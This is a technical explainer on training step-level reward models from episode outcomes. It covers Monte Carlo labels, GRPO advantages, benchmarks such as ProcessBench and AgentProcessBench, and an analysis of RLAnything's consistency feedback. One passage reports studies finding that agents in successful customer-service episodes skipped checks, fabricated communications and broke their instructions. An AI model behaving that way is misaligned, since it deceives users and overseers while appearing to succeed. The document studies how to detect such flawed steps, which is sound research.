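# Training reward models so that step verdicts agree with episode outcomes

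## Step verdicts, episode outcomes and why they can disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the work of another model. Developers use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They also use the scores to pick the best of several finished attempts. When a task takes many steps, a reward model can score the whole attempt or each step. Step scores show where an attempt went wrong, which a single overall score cannot, but training a model to give them normally requires laborious labeling of every step. It is often easy to check whether the whole attempt succeeded, so several recent training objectives use that outcome to improve the step scores. These objectives depend on the outcome carrying some information about the individual steps, which it does not always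 do.

### An episode and its outcome

AlfWorld is a text game in which a language model moves around a simulated household by issuing commands. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on this game, and one of the tasks is to clean a cup and then put it in the microwave. A competent attempt might take six steps: go to the countertop, take the cup, go to the sink, clean the cup, go to the microwave, and put the cup inside.

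The model that chooses the commands is called the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In the cup task, the state is everything the model has read and done so far, and the action is its next command. One complete attempt is an episode, also called a trajectory or rollout. In mathematics, the other main domain of this research, an episode is a written solution and its steps are usually paragraphs.

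The outcome is whether the episode succeeded, as determined by a checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts checkers by method. Some compare a final answer with a reference answer, some execute the work (for instance, by running a program against its tests), and some use a language model to judge the work against a reference. Papers record the outcome as 1 or 0, or as +1 or −1.

### Three kinds of reward model

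An outcome reward model scores a whole episode. In the original design, as Lambert describes it, the model predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the final answer will be correct. During training, every token gets the episode's label, so an error in the reasoning doesn't change the labels if the final answer is correct.

A process reward model scores each step. The usual version outputs a probability r that the step is correct, and its training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the step labels y, which are 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

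loss = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ], summed over the steps.

Suppose the model gives the cleaning step a probability of 0.9. The step adds 0.11 to the loss if its label is 1 and 2.30, about twenty times as much, if its label is 0. When a wrong label contradicts a confident prediction, training therefore pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction, which is why the quality of step labels matters so much.

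A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, then gives its verdict as text. It can judge whole episodes or single steps. Wang and colleagues prompt one to assess each AlfWorld step and finish with 1 or −1, and they sample three such judgments per step. The three can differ because the model generates new reasoning for each. How much they agree is the model's self-consistency on that step. Two verdicts of 1 and one of −1 average to 0.33, a weak endorsement.

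### Where step labels come from

People can label the steps. The best-known human-labelled set, PRM800K, covers about 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, but *StepWiser* (2025) considers such intensive annotation generally infeasible for larger and more varied data. The work is slow even for specialists. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions and assigned three to each case, adding up to two more when the three disagreed. They still discarded about 30% of the cases, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

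Monte Carlo estimation labels a step without an annotator. A model continues the episode from that step many times, and the label records how often the continuations succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight continuations per step. If five of eight reach the goal after "take the cup", the soft label for that step is 0.625. The hard label is 1, because a single success is enough. Labelling all six steps of the cup episode this way takes 48 partial episodes. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) needs fewer continuations because it uses binary search to find the first error, so their number grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The labels are still noisy, since a capable model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a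 good step.

Developers can also use a stronger model to label the steps. This requires a model that already judges steps well, and that model's mistakes end up in the labels. *SCAN* (2025) describes the approach as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one.

### Validity and promise

Monte Carlo labels have a problem that extra continuations do not cure: they measure a different quantity from the one a human annotator judges. Step validity is whether a step is correct in itself, given what came before. Step promise is the probability that an episode continued from the step will succeed. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write promise as the action-value function of reinforcement learning,

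Q(s, a) = the expected outcome if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual.

Suppose the policy in the cup task picks up a bowl, which is an invalid step. A decent policy will put the bowl back and take the cup, so perhaps seven of eight continuations succeed. The step's promise is then about 0.88, and its hard label is "correct". Promise also depends on which policy continues the episode. With a weaker policy, the same step might have a promise of 0.2, but it would still be invalid.

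Researchers do not agree on what "process reward model" means. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for a judge of validity and call an estimator of promise a value model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some of the literature defines process reward models as value functions. Two papers that report progress on "process reward models" may therefore be about different kinds of model.

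One reason to prefer promise in agent tasks is that, according to Xi and colleagues, actions there have no clear-cut correctness. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press the back button and lose almost nothing. Human labelling suggests that this difficulty is real but manageable. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as +1 (correct and helpful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful), and two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps. However, a step must advance the task to earn +1, so the label mixes validity with some progress towards the goal.

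Validity becomes hard to define once a mistake has happened. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where the right value is 3. The later algebra may follow every rule but still use the wrong number, so they label only the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole solution up to a given step, so once an error appears, every longer portion also counts as erroneous. AgentProcessBench gives −1 to a mistake and to the steps that depend on it, but only until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an independent subtask. Under that rule, cleaning the bowl is a bad step even if the policy cleans it well.

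### Four combinations

Good and bad steps can each occur in both successful and failed episodes. The cup task can produce all four combinations.

| | Episode succeeds | Episode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good step | The policy cleans the cup and later puts it in the microwave. | The policy cleans the cup but then puts it in the fridge and stops. |
| Bad step | The policy takes a bowl, notices, puts it back and finishes the task with the cup. | The policy puts the cup in the microwave unwashed and stops. |

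The bowl example is a recovered mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) handles such cases by instructing the labelling model to read each step together with its continuation, and to mark the step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. Mathematical solutions can also reach the right answer with the flaw unrepaired, because two errors cancel or the answer does not depend on the faulty line. The checker passes these solutions because it checks only the final answer.

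Cleaning the cup before going to the fridge was a sound step, but the episode failed because of one later choice.

A developer could label the steps by copying the episode's outcome onto each one. The bowl episode has eight steps: go to the countertop, take the bowl, put it back, take the cup, and then the four remaining steps of the original plan. Only one is bad, so seven of the eight copied labels are right. In the fridge episode, the first four steps are good and the last two (going to the fridge, putting the cup inside) are bad, so only two of the six copied labels are right. How inaccurate the copied labels are in practice depends on the coupling, meaning how far the correctness of the steps determines the outcome, and measured rates differ widely between tasks.

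### Group-relative policy optimisation

Cross-entropy training suits a model that outputs a probability for each step. A generative reward model instead outputs reasoning and a verdict, and there is usually no reference reasoning for it to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output. A common algorithm, used for both policies and reward models, is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses GRPO to train a judge.

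GRPO works on one input at a time. The model produces a group of outputs for that input, and a reward rule scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each output an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of outputs with a negative advantage. It also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

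Suppose a reward model judges the step "clean the cup" four times, and three judgments end in "good" and one in "bad". If the reward rule gives 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each "good" judgment then receives an advantage of +0.58, and the "bad" one receives −1.73.

The advantage applies to every token of an output, so the reasoning gains or loses probability along with the verdict. Careless reasoning that ends in the rewarded verdict gains as much as careful reasoning. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. If all four judgments had ended in "good", every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Lambert points out that the division enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all outputs score alike, and that some researchers propose leaving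 it out for that reason.

### Measures of a reward model

Process accuracy is how often the step verdicts match independent labels of step quality. Outcome accuracy is how often the step verdicts correctly predict the outcome. Wang and colleagues report both. Their independent labels for AlfWorld come from a majority vote over eight judgments by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so their process accuracy measures agreement with that model and is affected by any systematic errors in its judgments. The two accuracies can differ. A reward model that labels every step of the fridge episode bad correctly predicts the failure, but only two of its six verdicts are right.

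ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts have marked the first error, if there is one. A reward model must name that step or declare the solution free of errors. Zheng and colleagues compute its accuracy a on the solutions that contain an error and its accuracy b on those that do not, and combine them in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on erroneous and correct solutions, whereas elsewhere in machine learning it usually combines precision and recall. A model that never flags an error therefore scores zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on PRM800K that scored 53.1% on erroneous and 95.3% on correct solutions to grade-school problems, which gives an F1 of 68.2. Another of their models, trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored 18.9% and 96.6% on a harder subset. The ordinary average of those two accuracies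 is 57.8, but the F1 is 31.6 because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure.

In the same experiments, F1 averaged over the four ProcessBench subsets was 56.5 with human labels, 46.5 with labels from a stronger model and 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels. The stronger model and the Monte Carlo procedure labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so comparing those two is fair. The human labels covered a different and smaller set of about 264,000, which makes their lead more striking but harder to attribute to the labels alone.

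For agents, the corresponding measure is first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench. It is the share of episodes in which the reward model's first −1 label falls on the same step as people's first −1 label. An episode also counts as a match if neither labels any step −1. In the fridge episode, the first error is step five, so a reward model that labels only step six −1 gets five of six step labels right but misses the first error. The best model that Fan, Chen and colleagues tested matched 81.6% of step labels but scored only 65.8% on first-error accuracy. This measure pools episodes with and without errors, so a model that never labels a step −1 still gets credit for every episode without a mistake, whereas its ProcessBench F1 would be zero.

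Best-of-N selection tests how well a reward model picks correct answers. A policy produces N attempts at each task, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring attempt becomes the answer. The reward model is judged by the share of tasks on which that answer is correct. A process reward model must first combine its step scores into one number, and the method can change which attempt it selects. Suppose attempt A has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and attempt B has 0.95, 0.6 and 0.99. Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.73 for A and 0.56 for B, so they would select A. Xi and colleagues use the score of the last step, so they would select B.

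Best-of-N evaluation counts only whether the chosen answer is correct, so a reward model that judges steps poorly can outscore one that judges them better. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo labelled solutions with one trained on human labels. With eight attempts per problem, the Monte Carlo model chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time on average, against 64.9% for the human-label model, but it scored more than 16 points lower on ProcessBench, which tests step judgements. Neither model beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which reached 66.2%.

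## Checking that the outcome says something about the steps

Before training on outcomes, a developer needs to know how often they would mislead a model about individual steps. This depends partly on how tightly the outcome is coupled to the validity of the steps. The coupling is tight in mathematics, where Fan, Cong and colleagues argue that someone who knows which steps of a solution are valid can nearly always tell whether the final answer is right. The reverse inference is weaker because a wrong answer shows only that there is an error somewhere, so marking every step wrong mislabels the sound ones, as in the fridge episode. It therefore matters whether a study compares the outcome with the reasoning as a whole or with each step.

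### Guessing between two answers

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes with the soundness of the reasoning as a whole on two tasks. In the first, models solved competition math problems from MATH-500, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each solution's reasoning and answer against a reference solution. In the second, models read two responses to a prompt from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, then wrote a critique and chose the response they judged better. The outcome was whether the choice matched the human preference. A critique counted as sound if Gemini found that it made much the same points as one written by a person.

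In mathematics, disagreement between reasoning and answer was extremely rare for every model. In pairwise judging, a flawed critique accompanied 26.10% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% of those by RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small model trained as a judge. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but its critique credited that answer's structure and marked both as factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical inaccuracies. A wrong choice almost never came with a sound critique.

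Guessing explains much of the contrast. Let s be the share of cases in which the reasoning is sound, and assume that sound reasoning always leads to the right answer. Let g be the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. Then

share of right answers with unsound reasoning = (1 − s)g / [s + (1 − s)g].

With s = 0.6 and two options, g is 0.5 and the share is 25%, while with four options the share is 14%. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999 and the model guesses blindly, the share falls to 0.07%. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that developers often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from mathematical training data, or rewrite them so the model must supply the answer. A pairwise judge can't avoid the problem this way because its task is to choose between two responses.

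The two tasks also differed in how Gemini assessed the reasoning. For pairwise judging, Gemini compared critiques with human ones, and its assessments agreed with hand labels in 45 of 49 test cases. When it judged the critiques without a human one to compare, it was right in only 36. It assessed the mathematical solutions in a way closer to this second method, although it had a reference solution to help. It may therefore have missed some faulty reasoning in the solutions, which would make the mathematics figure too low.

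### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Other measurements in mathematics and science find far more faulty reasoning behind right answers. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. (A method for training reward models has the same name.) Eighteen experts labelled whether each final answer was right and whether the reasoning soundly led to it. In 16.98% of the solutions, the answer was right but the derivation was flawed. In one illustration, a solution calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 using the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the correct area.

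Crediting flawed derivations that reach right answers affected training. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained two policies with a reward for right answers, then trained them again with a reward that also required a checker, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, to find the reasoning sound. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 37.12% to 41.70% for the smaller policy and from 43.15% to 47.07% for the larger one. However, the larger policy's accuracy on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.26% to 31.60%. The checker detected only 45.92% of the benchmark's flawed derivations with right answers. The experiment trained policies, but a reward model that learns from outcomes would also learn from credit given to flawed reasoning.

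The high rate in PRIME and the low rate on MATH-500 can both be correct, partly because of how PRIME selected its solutions. GPT-OSS-120B judged each candidate solution eight times, and the benchmark kept only those with split verdicts, which removed the obviously sound and obviously faulty ones. The 16.98% probably describes the solutions that remained, because the detection rates reported for right answers with flawed derivations all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 429, which is 17% of 2,530. A developer should not expect the same rate in an ordinary sample of solutions.

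The definition of an error matters just as much. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 solutions by leading models to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In eight of those, the model abandoned the faulty line of reasoning or later repaired the error. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation or algebra that did not change the requested answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. The error rate among solutions with right answers is therefore 15.6% if any false step counts, or 1.3% if only one that undermines the argument does, but a model that judges steps needs to catch the false steps in all 24.

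A model can reach the right answer to an open-ended problem without sound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, asked a model for only final answers and took its 64 most likely candidates for each problem. These included the right answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems on which the model's written solutions had jumped to the right answer without a derivation. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in training. In such cases, g in the formula above can be far higher than blind guessing would suggest. Raising g from 0.001 to 0.3 increases the share of right answers that have unsound reasoning from 0.07% to 17%. A problem set that the model may already have seen therefore needs checking even if its answers are hard to guess.

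### Rescued steps and blamed steps

Using outcomes as step labels marks mistakes as correct when the policy later repairs them, like taking the bowl, and marks sound steps as wrong when a failure follows, like cleaning the cup in the fridge episode. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* calls these errors false positives and false negatives. It studies them in Monte Carlo labels, but copying the outcome of a single episode causes them too.

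Using extra continuations to label steps can mislabel fewer good steps but more bad ones. Suppose a good step has a promise of 0.3 because the rest of the task is hard. Episodes continued from it fail 70% of the time, so a copied outcome mislabels the step 70% of the time. A hard Monte Carlo label marks the step bad only if all eight continuations fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Now suppose a bad step has the same promise because the policy can sometimes repair the mistake. The copied outcome mislabels this step 30% of the time, and the hard label mislabels it about 94% of the time.

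The noise-aware paper compared hard labels with human ones on PRM800K. Between 61.0% and 66.5% of the labels matched, depending on which of seven models supplied the continuations. These figures combine both errors, so they do not show which was more common. In one solution from the paper, a model trained on such Monte Carlo labels gave a correct conversion from base 3 a score of only 40.3 out of 100, although it scored the two preceding steps above 90. In another, it gave 88.9 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

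The more common labeling error depends on the strength of the model that continues the episode. *SCAN* compared Monte Carlo labels with the expert-marked first errors in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions that the continuing model seldom solved from the beginning, where it often failed even after correct steps. A more capable model repaired early mistakes on questions it usually solved, so the labels placed the first error too late. Replacing a weak model with a strong one will therefore reduce the number of good steps labeled as wrong, but may increase the number of bad steps labeled as correct.

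### Step errors in agent episodes

AgentProcessBench lets researchers compare outcomes with individual steps in agent tasks. Its 1,000 episodes come from HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (research with web tools), BFCL (tool calls over several turns) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations). Fan, Chen and colleagues report the shares of good, neutral and bad steps in successful and failed episodes. The last two columns below are estimates that combine those shares with the number and average length of the episodes. Neither column counts neutral steps as errors.

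| Source | Bad steps in successful episodes | Good steps in failed episodes | Error from copying the outcome | Error from calling every step good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 25.5% | about 20% | about 40% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 27.1% | about 24% | about 52% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 64.3% | about 37% | about 19% |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 47.3% | about 30% | about 30% |

In all four sources, an episode's success is fairly good evidence that its steps are good. Failure is much weaker evidence that they are bad. In BFCL, almost two-thirds of the steps in failed episodes are good, so labeling all of those steps bad to match the outcome would produce about twice as many errors as labeling them all good.

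The BFCL outcomes are still informative about the steps. Bad steps make up 31.9% of the steps in failed episodes, about eight times the 3.8% in successful ones. A training objective may be able to use that difference even though copied labels are poor.

The timing of mistakes helps to explain why the sources differ. Fan, Chen and colleagues found that first errors in τ²-Bench tend to come later in an episode, often when the agent breaks a company policy or misreads a new request. The good steps before that point are then part of a failed episode. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors are in step one, such as an invalid tool call, so failed episodes contain fewer good steps. The labelling rule also contributes, because it counts a step as bad if it depends on an earlier mistake. A single early mistake could therefore account for many of the bad labels, so the high share of bad steps in failed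 episodes does not establish Fan, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that failures come from an accumulation of mistakes.

Some studies of agents report much higher rates of error in successful episodes because they count episodes rather than steps and include breaches of procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) looked for skipped checks, fabricated communications and similar breaches in successful episodes of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It found them in 27–78% of successes, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). A language model flagged the breaches, and a review of all 32 flagged episodes in which GPT-5 performed airline tasks confirmed 30. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect τ²-Bench score. The most common violation across all of that model's episodes was writing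 to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade.

Counting by step rather than by episode can account for much of the gap. Successful τ²-Bench episodes in AgentProcessBench average 12.6 steps, and 8.0% of those steps are bad. If bad steps occurred independently, about 65% of the episodes would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because bad steps tend to cluster, but it could still be far higher than 8%. Developers also need to decide whether breaches of procedure matter. If breaches matter, a checker that scores only the final result will give false credit to steps that breach procedure.

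### The four-cell check

Published rates vary too much to replace a measurement on the developer's own task, but a small sample is enough to reveal a serious problem. The developer draws about 50 episodes at random from the policy that the reward model will judge, labels every step by hand and counts the steps in each combination of step quality and outcome. If successes are rare, it is better to draw 25 successful and 25 failed episodes, then weight the two groups by how often each occurs under the policy.

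The labelling rules should be fixed first and should state whether a "bad" step is invalid or merely unhelpful, and how to label steps that build on an earlier mistake. Labellers should not see the outcome. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that access to the reference answers may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss.

Suppose 30 of the 50 episodes succeed and 20 fail, and the labels give these counts:

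| | Episode succeeds | Episode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good step | 162 | 63 |
| Bad step | 18 | 77 |

Successful episodes contain 18 bad steps and failed episodes contain 63 good ones, so the outcome is misleading for 81 of the 320 steps, or 25%. The separate rates for each column are more useful. In successful episodes, 10% of steps are bad (18 of 180), while in failed episodes, 45% are good (63 of 140).

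Copying the outcome to every step mislabels 25% of the 320 steps, only slightly better than the 30% (95 steps) mislabeled by calling every step good. The outcome is still informative, because 55% of the steps in failed episodes are bad, compared with 10% in successful ones. With these counts, the developer could reasonably use success as evidence that steps are good, but should not label every step of a failed episode bad. An objective that combines the outcome with the reward model's own judgment of each step would be worth trying. If the two shares of bad steps were instead 10% and 12%, the outcome would provide almost no information about the steps, and the developer would need another source of labels.

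These percentages are less certain than they would be with 320 independent labels, because steps in the same episode are related. The 18 bad steps in successful episodes might all come from four or five episodes. Yeadon and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole questions, each with all its solutions, 2,000 times and recalculating their results each time. A developer can resample whole episodes in the same way to see how much the percentages vary.

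Labelling errors also limit this check, so two people should label at least some of the episodes independently. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first one. If two labellers disagree on 10% of steps, a 10% rate of bad steps in successful episodes could come mostly from labelling errors.

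Failed episodes in which every step is labelled good are worth rechecking. In an agent task, the cause of failure may be outside the policy's control, such as a website that stopped working. In mathematics, a complete solution made only of valid steps should reach the right answer, so either the labeller missed an error or the checker is wrong. A checker can be wrong because its reference answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

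## Rewarding each step verdict for agreeing with the outcome

*RLAnything*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trains a generative reward model at the same time as the policy it judges. The reward model samples several verdicts on each step, and each verdict gets a higher reward if it agrees with the episode's outcome and the other verdicts on that step. Wang and colleagues call this consistency feedback. It requires a checker for the outcome, but no step labels.

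### The reward for one verdict

The reward model judges a step m times. Each verdict S is +1 for good or −1 for bad, and the outcome O is +1 for success or −1 for failure. If M is the mean of the m verdicts, Wang and colleagues define the quality of the step as

R = O + λM,

and verdict j then earns

reward = R × S_j.

A positive R means that the step counts as good, so a "good" verdict earns R and a "bad" verdict loses the same amount. A negative R does the opposite. The constant λ sets how much the verdicts count relative to the outcome. Wang and colleagues use λ = 1 by default and three verdicts per step, which gives these values:

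| Verdicts | M | R after success | R after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| three good | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| two good, one bad | 1/3 | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| one good, two bad | −1/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| three bad | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The paper gives the range of R as −1 to 1, but at λ = 1 it is −2 to 2. Wang and colleagues interpret a value near zero as uncertainty about the step, because the verdicts and the outcome disagree.

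In AlfWorld, the reward model's input includes the policy's prompt, its reasoning and chosen command, and the game's next observation, but nothing from later in the episode. The model is instructed to answer 1 only if the command suits the observation and the goal, the reasoning mentions no invented objects, and the next observation fits the action. These criteria mostly concern whether the step is valid, whereas O depends on everything the policy does afterwards.

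The policy learns from R as well. For each task, Wang and colleagues standardise R across the episodes at the same step number, so the fourth step of one attempt is compared with the fourth step of the others. Within failed episodes, a step with two good verdicts has an R of −2/3 and a step with three bad ones has −2, so the policy can learn that the first was better. If every verdict repeated the outcome, R would equal 2O at every step, and the policy would learn exactly what it would from the outcome alone. So the verdicts help the policy only where they differ from the outcome. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to train agents that operate command lines, desktops and other tools. It also compares steps by number, because similar states are hard to group in such settings.

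### A worked example

Suppose the reward model judges "go to the sink" three times and answers "good", "bad" and "bad". M is −1/3. If the episode succeeds, R is 2/3 and the three verdicts receive rewards of 0.67, −0.67 and −0.67. Their mean is −0.22 and their standard deviation is 0.63, so standardising gives advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training makes the "good" verdict and its reasoning more likely, although the other two verdicts were "bad".

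If the episode fails, R is −4/3 and the rewards are −1.33, 1.33 and 1.33. The advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, which are the advantages after a success with their signs reversed. The magnitude of R is twice as large after the failure, but the updates are equally strong.

### Standardising removes the size of R

The equal strength is no coincidence. Every verdict on a step earns either R or −R, so the standard deviation of the rewards is proportional to the size of R, and dividing by it cancels that size:

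advantage of verdict j = (sign of R) × (S_j − M) / √(1 − M²).

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes a similar effect in groups of two samples, where the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In consistency feedback, it happens with any number of verdicts because their rewards take only two values.

λ can affect the advantages only by changing the sign of R. In a split vote, M lies strictly between −1 and 1, so λM is smaller in magnitude than O when λ is 1 or less. R then always has the same sign as the outcome, and the advantages are identical to those from a simpler reward, O × S_j, which gives +1 to a verdict that matches the outcome and −1 to one that does not. The self-consistency term therefore has no effect on the reward model's training. Nor does R act as a measure of certainty, since a step with R = 2/3 trains the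 model as strongly as one with R = −4/3.

The majority outweighs the outcome only when |λM| is greater than 1. With three verdicts, M is 1/3 or −1/3 in every split vote, so training follows the outcome when λ is below 3 and the majority when λ is above 3. Above 3, R has the sign of the majority in every split vote, and the outcome no longer affects the reward model. Only with more verdicts can training follow the majority in some split votes and the outcome in others. With eight verdicts and λ = 2.5, for example, a six-to-two majority (M = 0.5) outweighs the outcome, but a five-to-three majority (M = 0.25) does not.

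This derivation follows from Algorithm 1 of the paper, which standardises R × S_j across the verdicts on each step, but one reported result does not fit it. Setting λ to 1/4 or to 1 should train the reward model identically, yet Wang and colleagues report step accuracies nearly four points apart. They held the policy's own λ at 1, so the gap cannot come from a difference in the policy's reward. Either the gap is variation between runs or the training code standardises differently. Anyone using the released code (Gen-Verse/Open-AgentRL) should check which rewards it groups together and whether it divides by their standard deviation.

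The effect of λ depends heavily on the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares with the original GRPO, subtracts the group mean but omits this division. The advantages in the sink example would then be +0.89, −0.44 and −0.44 after success, and −1.78, +0.89 and +0.89 after failure. The update is twice as strong when the majority agrees with the outcome as when only the minority does. At λ = 1/4 it would be only 1.18 times as strong. Without the division, λ therefore has its intended effect, although the update from a split vote at λ = 1 still always moves towards the outcome.

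### Unanimous votes teach nothing

When all three verdicts agree, they earn the same reward. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards gives GRPO no useful advantage. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would not help, because subtracting the mean already makes every reward zero.

A reward model that calls the bowl step good three times out of three therefore learns nothing from that step, whether the episode succeeds or fails. Unanimous verdicts become more common as a model grows more confident. If each verdict is "good" with probability 0.5, all three agree 25% of the time. They agree 73% of the time at a probability of 0.9 and 86% of the time at 0.95.

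Sampling more verdicts makes a split vote more likely. If one verdict has a probability of 0.95, eight samples split 34% of the time, compared with 14% for three. But each verdict includes written reasoning, so sampling more of them takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues sample 16 AlfWorld tasks per training step, with eight episodes per task and up to 40 steps per episode. Three verdicts per episode step can therefore mean 15,360 verdicts per training step, not counting any rewritten tasks, and eight can mean 40,960.

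Skipping unanimous votes avoids a problem with copying the outcome onto every step. When a model is trained with cross-entropy on copied labels, a misleading outcome does the most damage on steps where the model was surest. Consistency feedback does not update the model when its verdicts are unanimous, so in effect it copies the outcome only onto steps where the model is unsure.

This protects sound judgments only partly. Suppose the model calls the cleaning step good 90% of the time. In failed episodes, 27% of its votes on that step still split, and each split vote pushes the model towards "bad". The same mechanism also makes confident mistakes slower to correct.

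### Recovered mistakes and sound steps in failed episodes

Suppose the reward model judges "take the bowl" in the bowl episode three times, as good, bad and bad, and the majority is right. The episode succeeds, R is 2/3, and the mistaken "good" verdict receives +1.41, while each correct "bad" verdict receives −0.71.

The fridge episode fails even though its cleaning step is sound. If the verdicts on that step are good, good and bad, R is −2/3. The mistaken "bad" verdict receives +1.41, and each correct "good" verdict receives −0.71. In both episodes, training moves the model away from the verdict that the majority correctly gave.

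These errors could cancel out if the same step appeared in many episodes with different outcomes. Whether they do depends on the step's promise. The reward model cannot see the later steps, so its verdict on a given command in a given situation has the same probabilities whether the episode goes on to succeed or fail. For a fixed pattern of verdicts, the update after a failure is the exact reverse of the update after a success. The net push is therefore proportional to

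2 × promise − 1.

This is positive when the promise is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Over many episodes, Algorithm 1 with λ up to 1 trains the model to answer "good" for steps that usually lead to success and "bad" for steps that usually lead to failure. Cleaning the cup will get the right verdict if the policy usually finishes the task from there. The bowl step will get the wrong verdict because its promise was 7/8, so seven of every eight split votes push towards "good", and extra episodes reinforce the error.

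The cut-off of 0.5 is the same for every task, so the reward model can be pushed towards calling a correct step "bad" because the policy usually fails the task. Suppose all eight attempts at a task begin by going to the countertop, which is the right first step, and two of them succeed. The promise of that step is about 0.25, the success rate of the task. If the reward model's verdicts on the step are split in every attempt, two updates push it towards "good" and six towards "bad". On a task that the policy solves six times out of eight, the same step would be pushed towards "good".

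Promise also changes as the policy learns. When the policy gets better at recovering from errors, the promise of those errors rises, and for more of them it exceeds 0.5. The reward model then learns to give them positive verdicts, although the steps themselves haven't changed.

The four-cell check gives a rough estimate of how often the updates push towards the wrong verdict. In its worked example, the outcome was misleading for a quarter of the steps, so about a quarter of the updates would be wrong if split votes were spread evenly across steps. Split votes are probably more common on steps that are hard to judge, so a developer should count the four combinations only among steps with split votes. This requires only the hand labels from the check and three verdicts per step from the untrained reward model.

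### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Wang and colleagues support the objective with two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns what they call reward precision, the probability that a step in a successful episode has a higher mean verdict than the step with the same number in a failed episode. Let p₊ be the probability that a verdict on the successful episode's step is "good", and p₋ the probability that a verdict on the failed episode's step is "bad". The theorem states that, as the number of verdicts m grows, precision approaches 1 if and only if

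p₊ + p₋ > 1.

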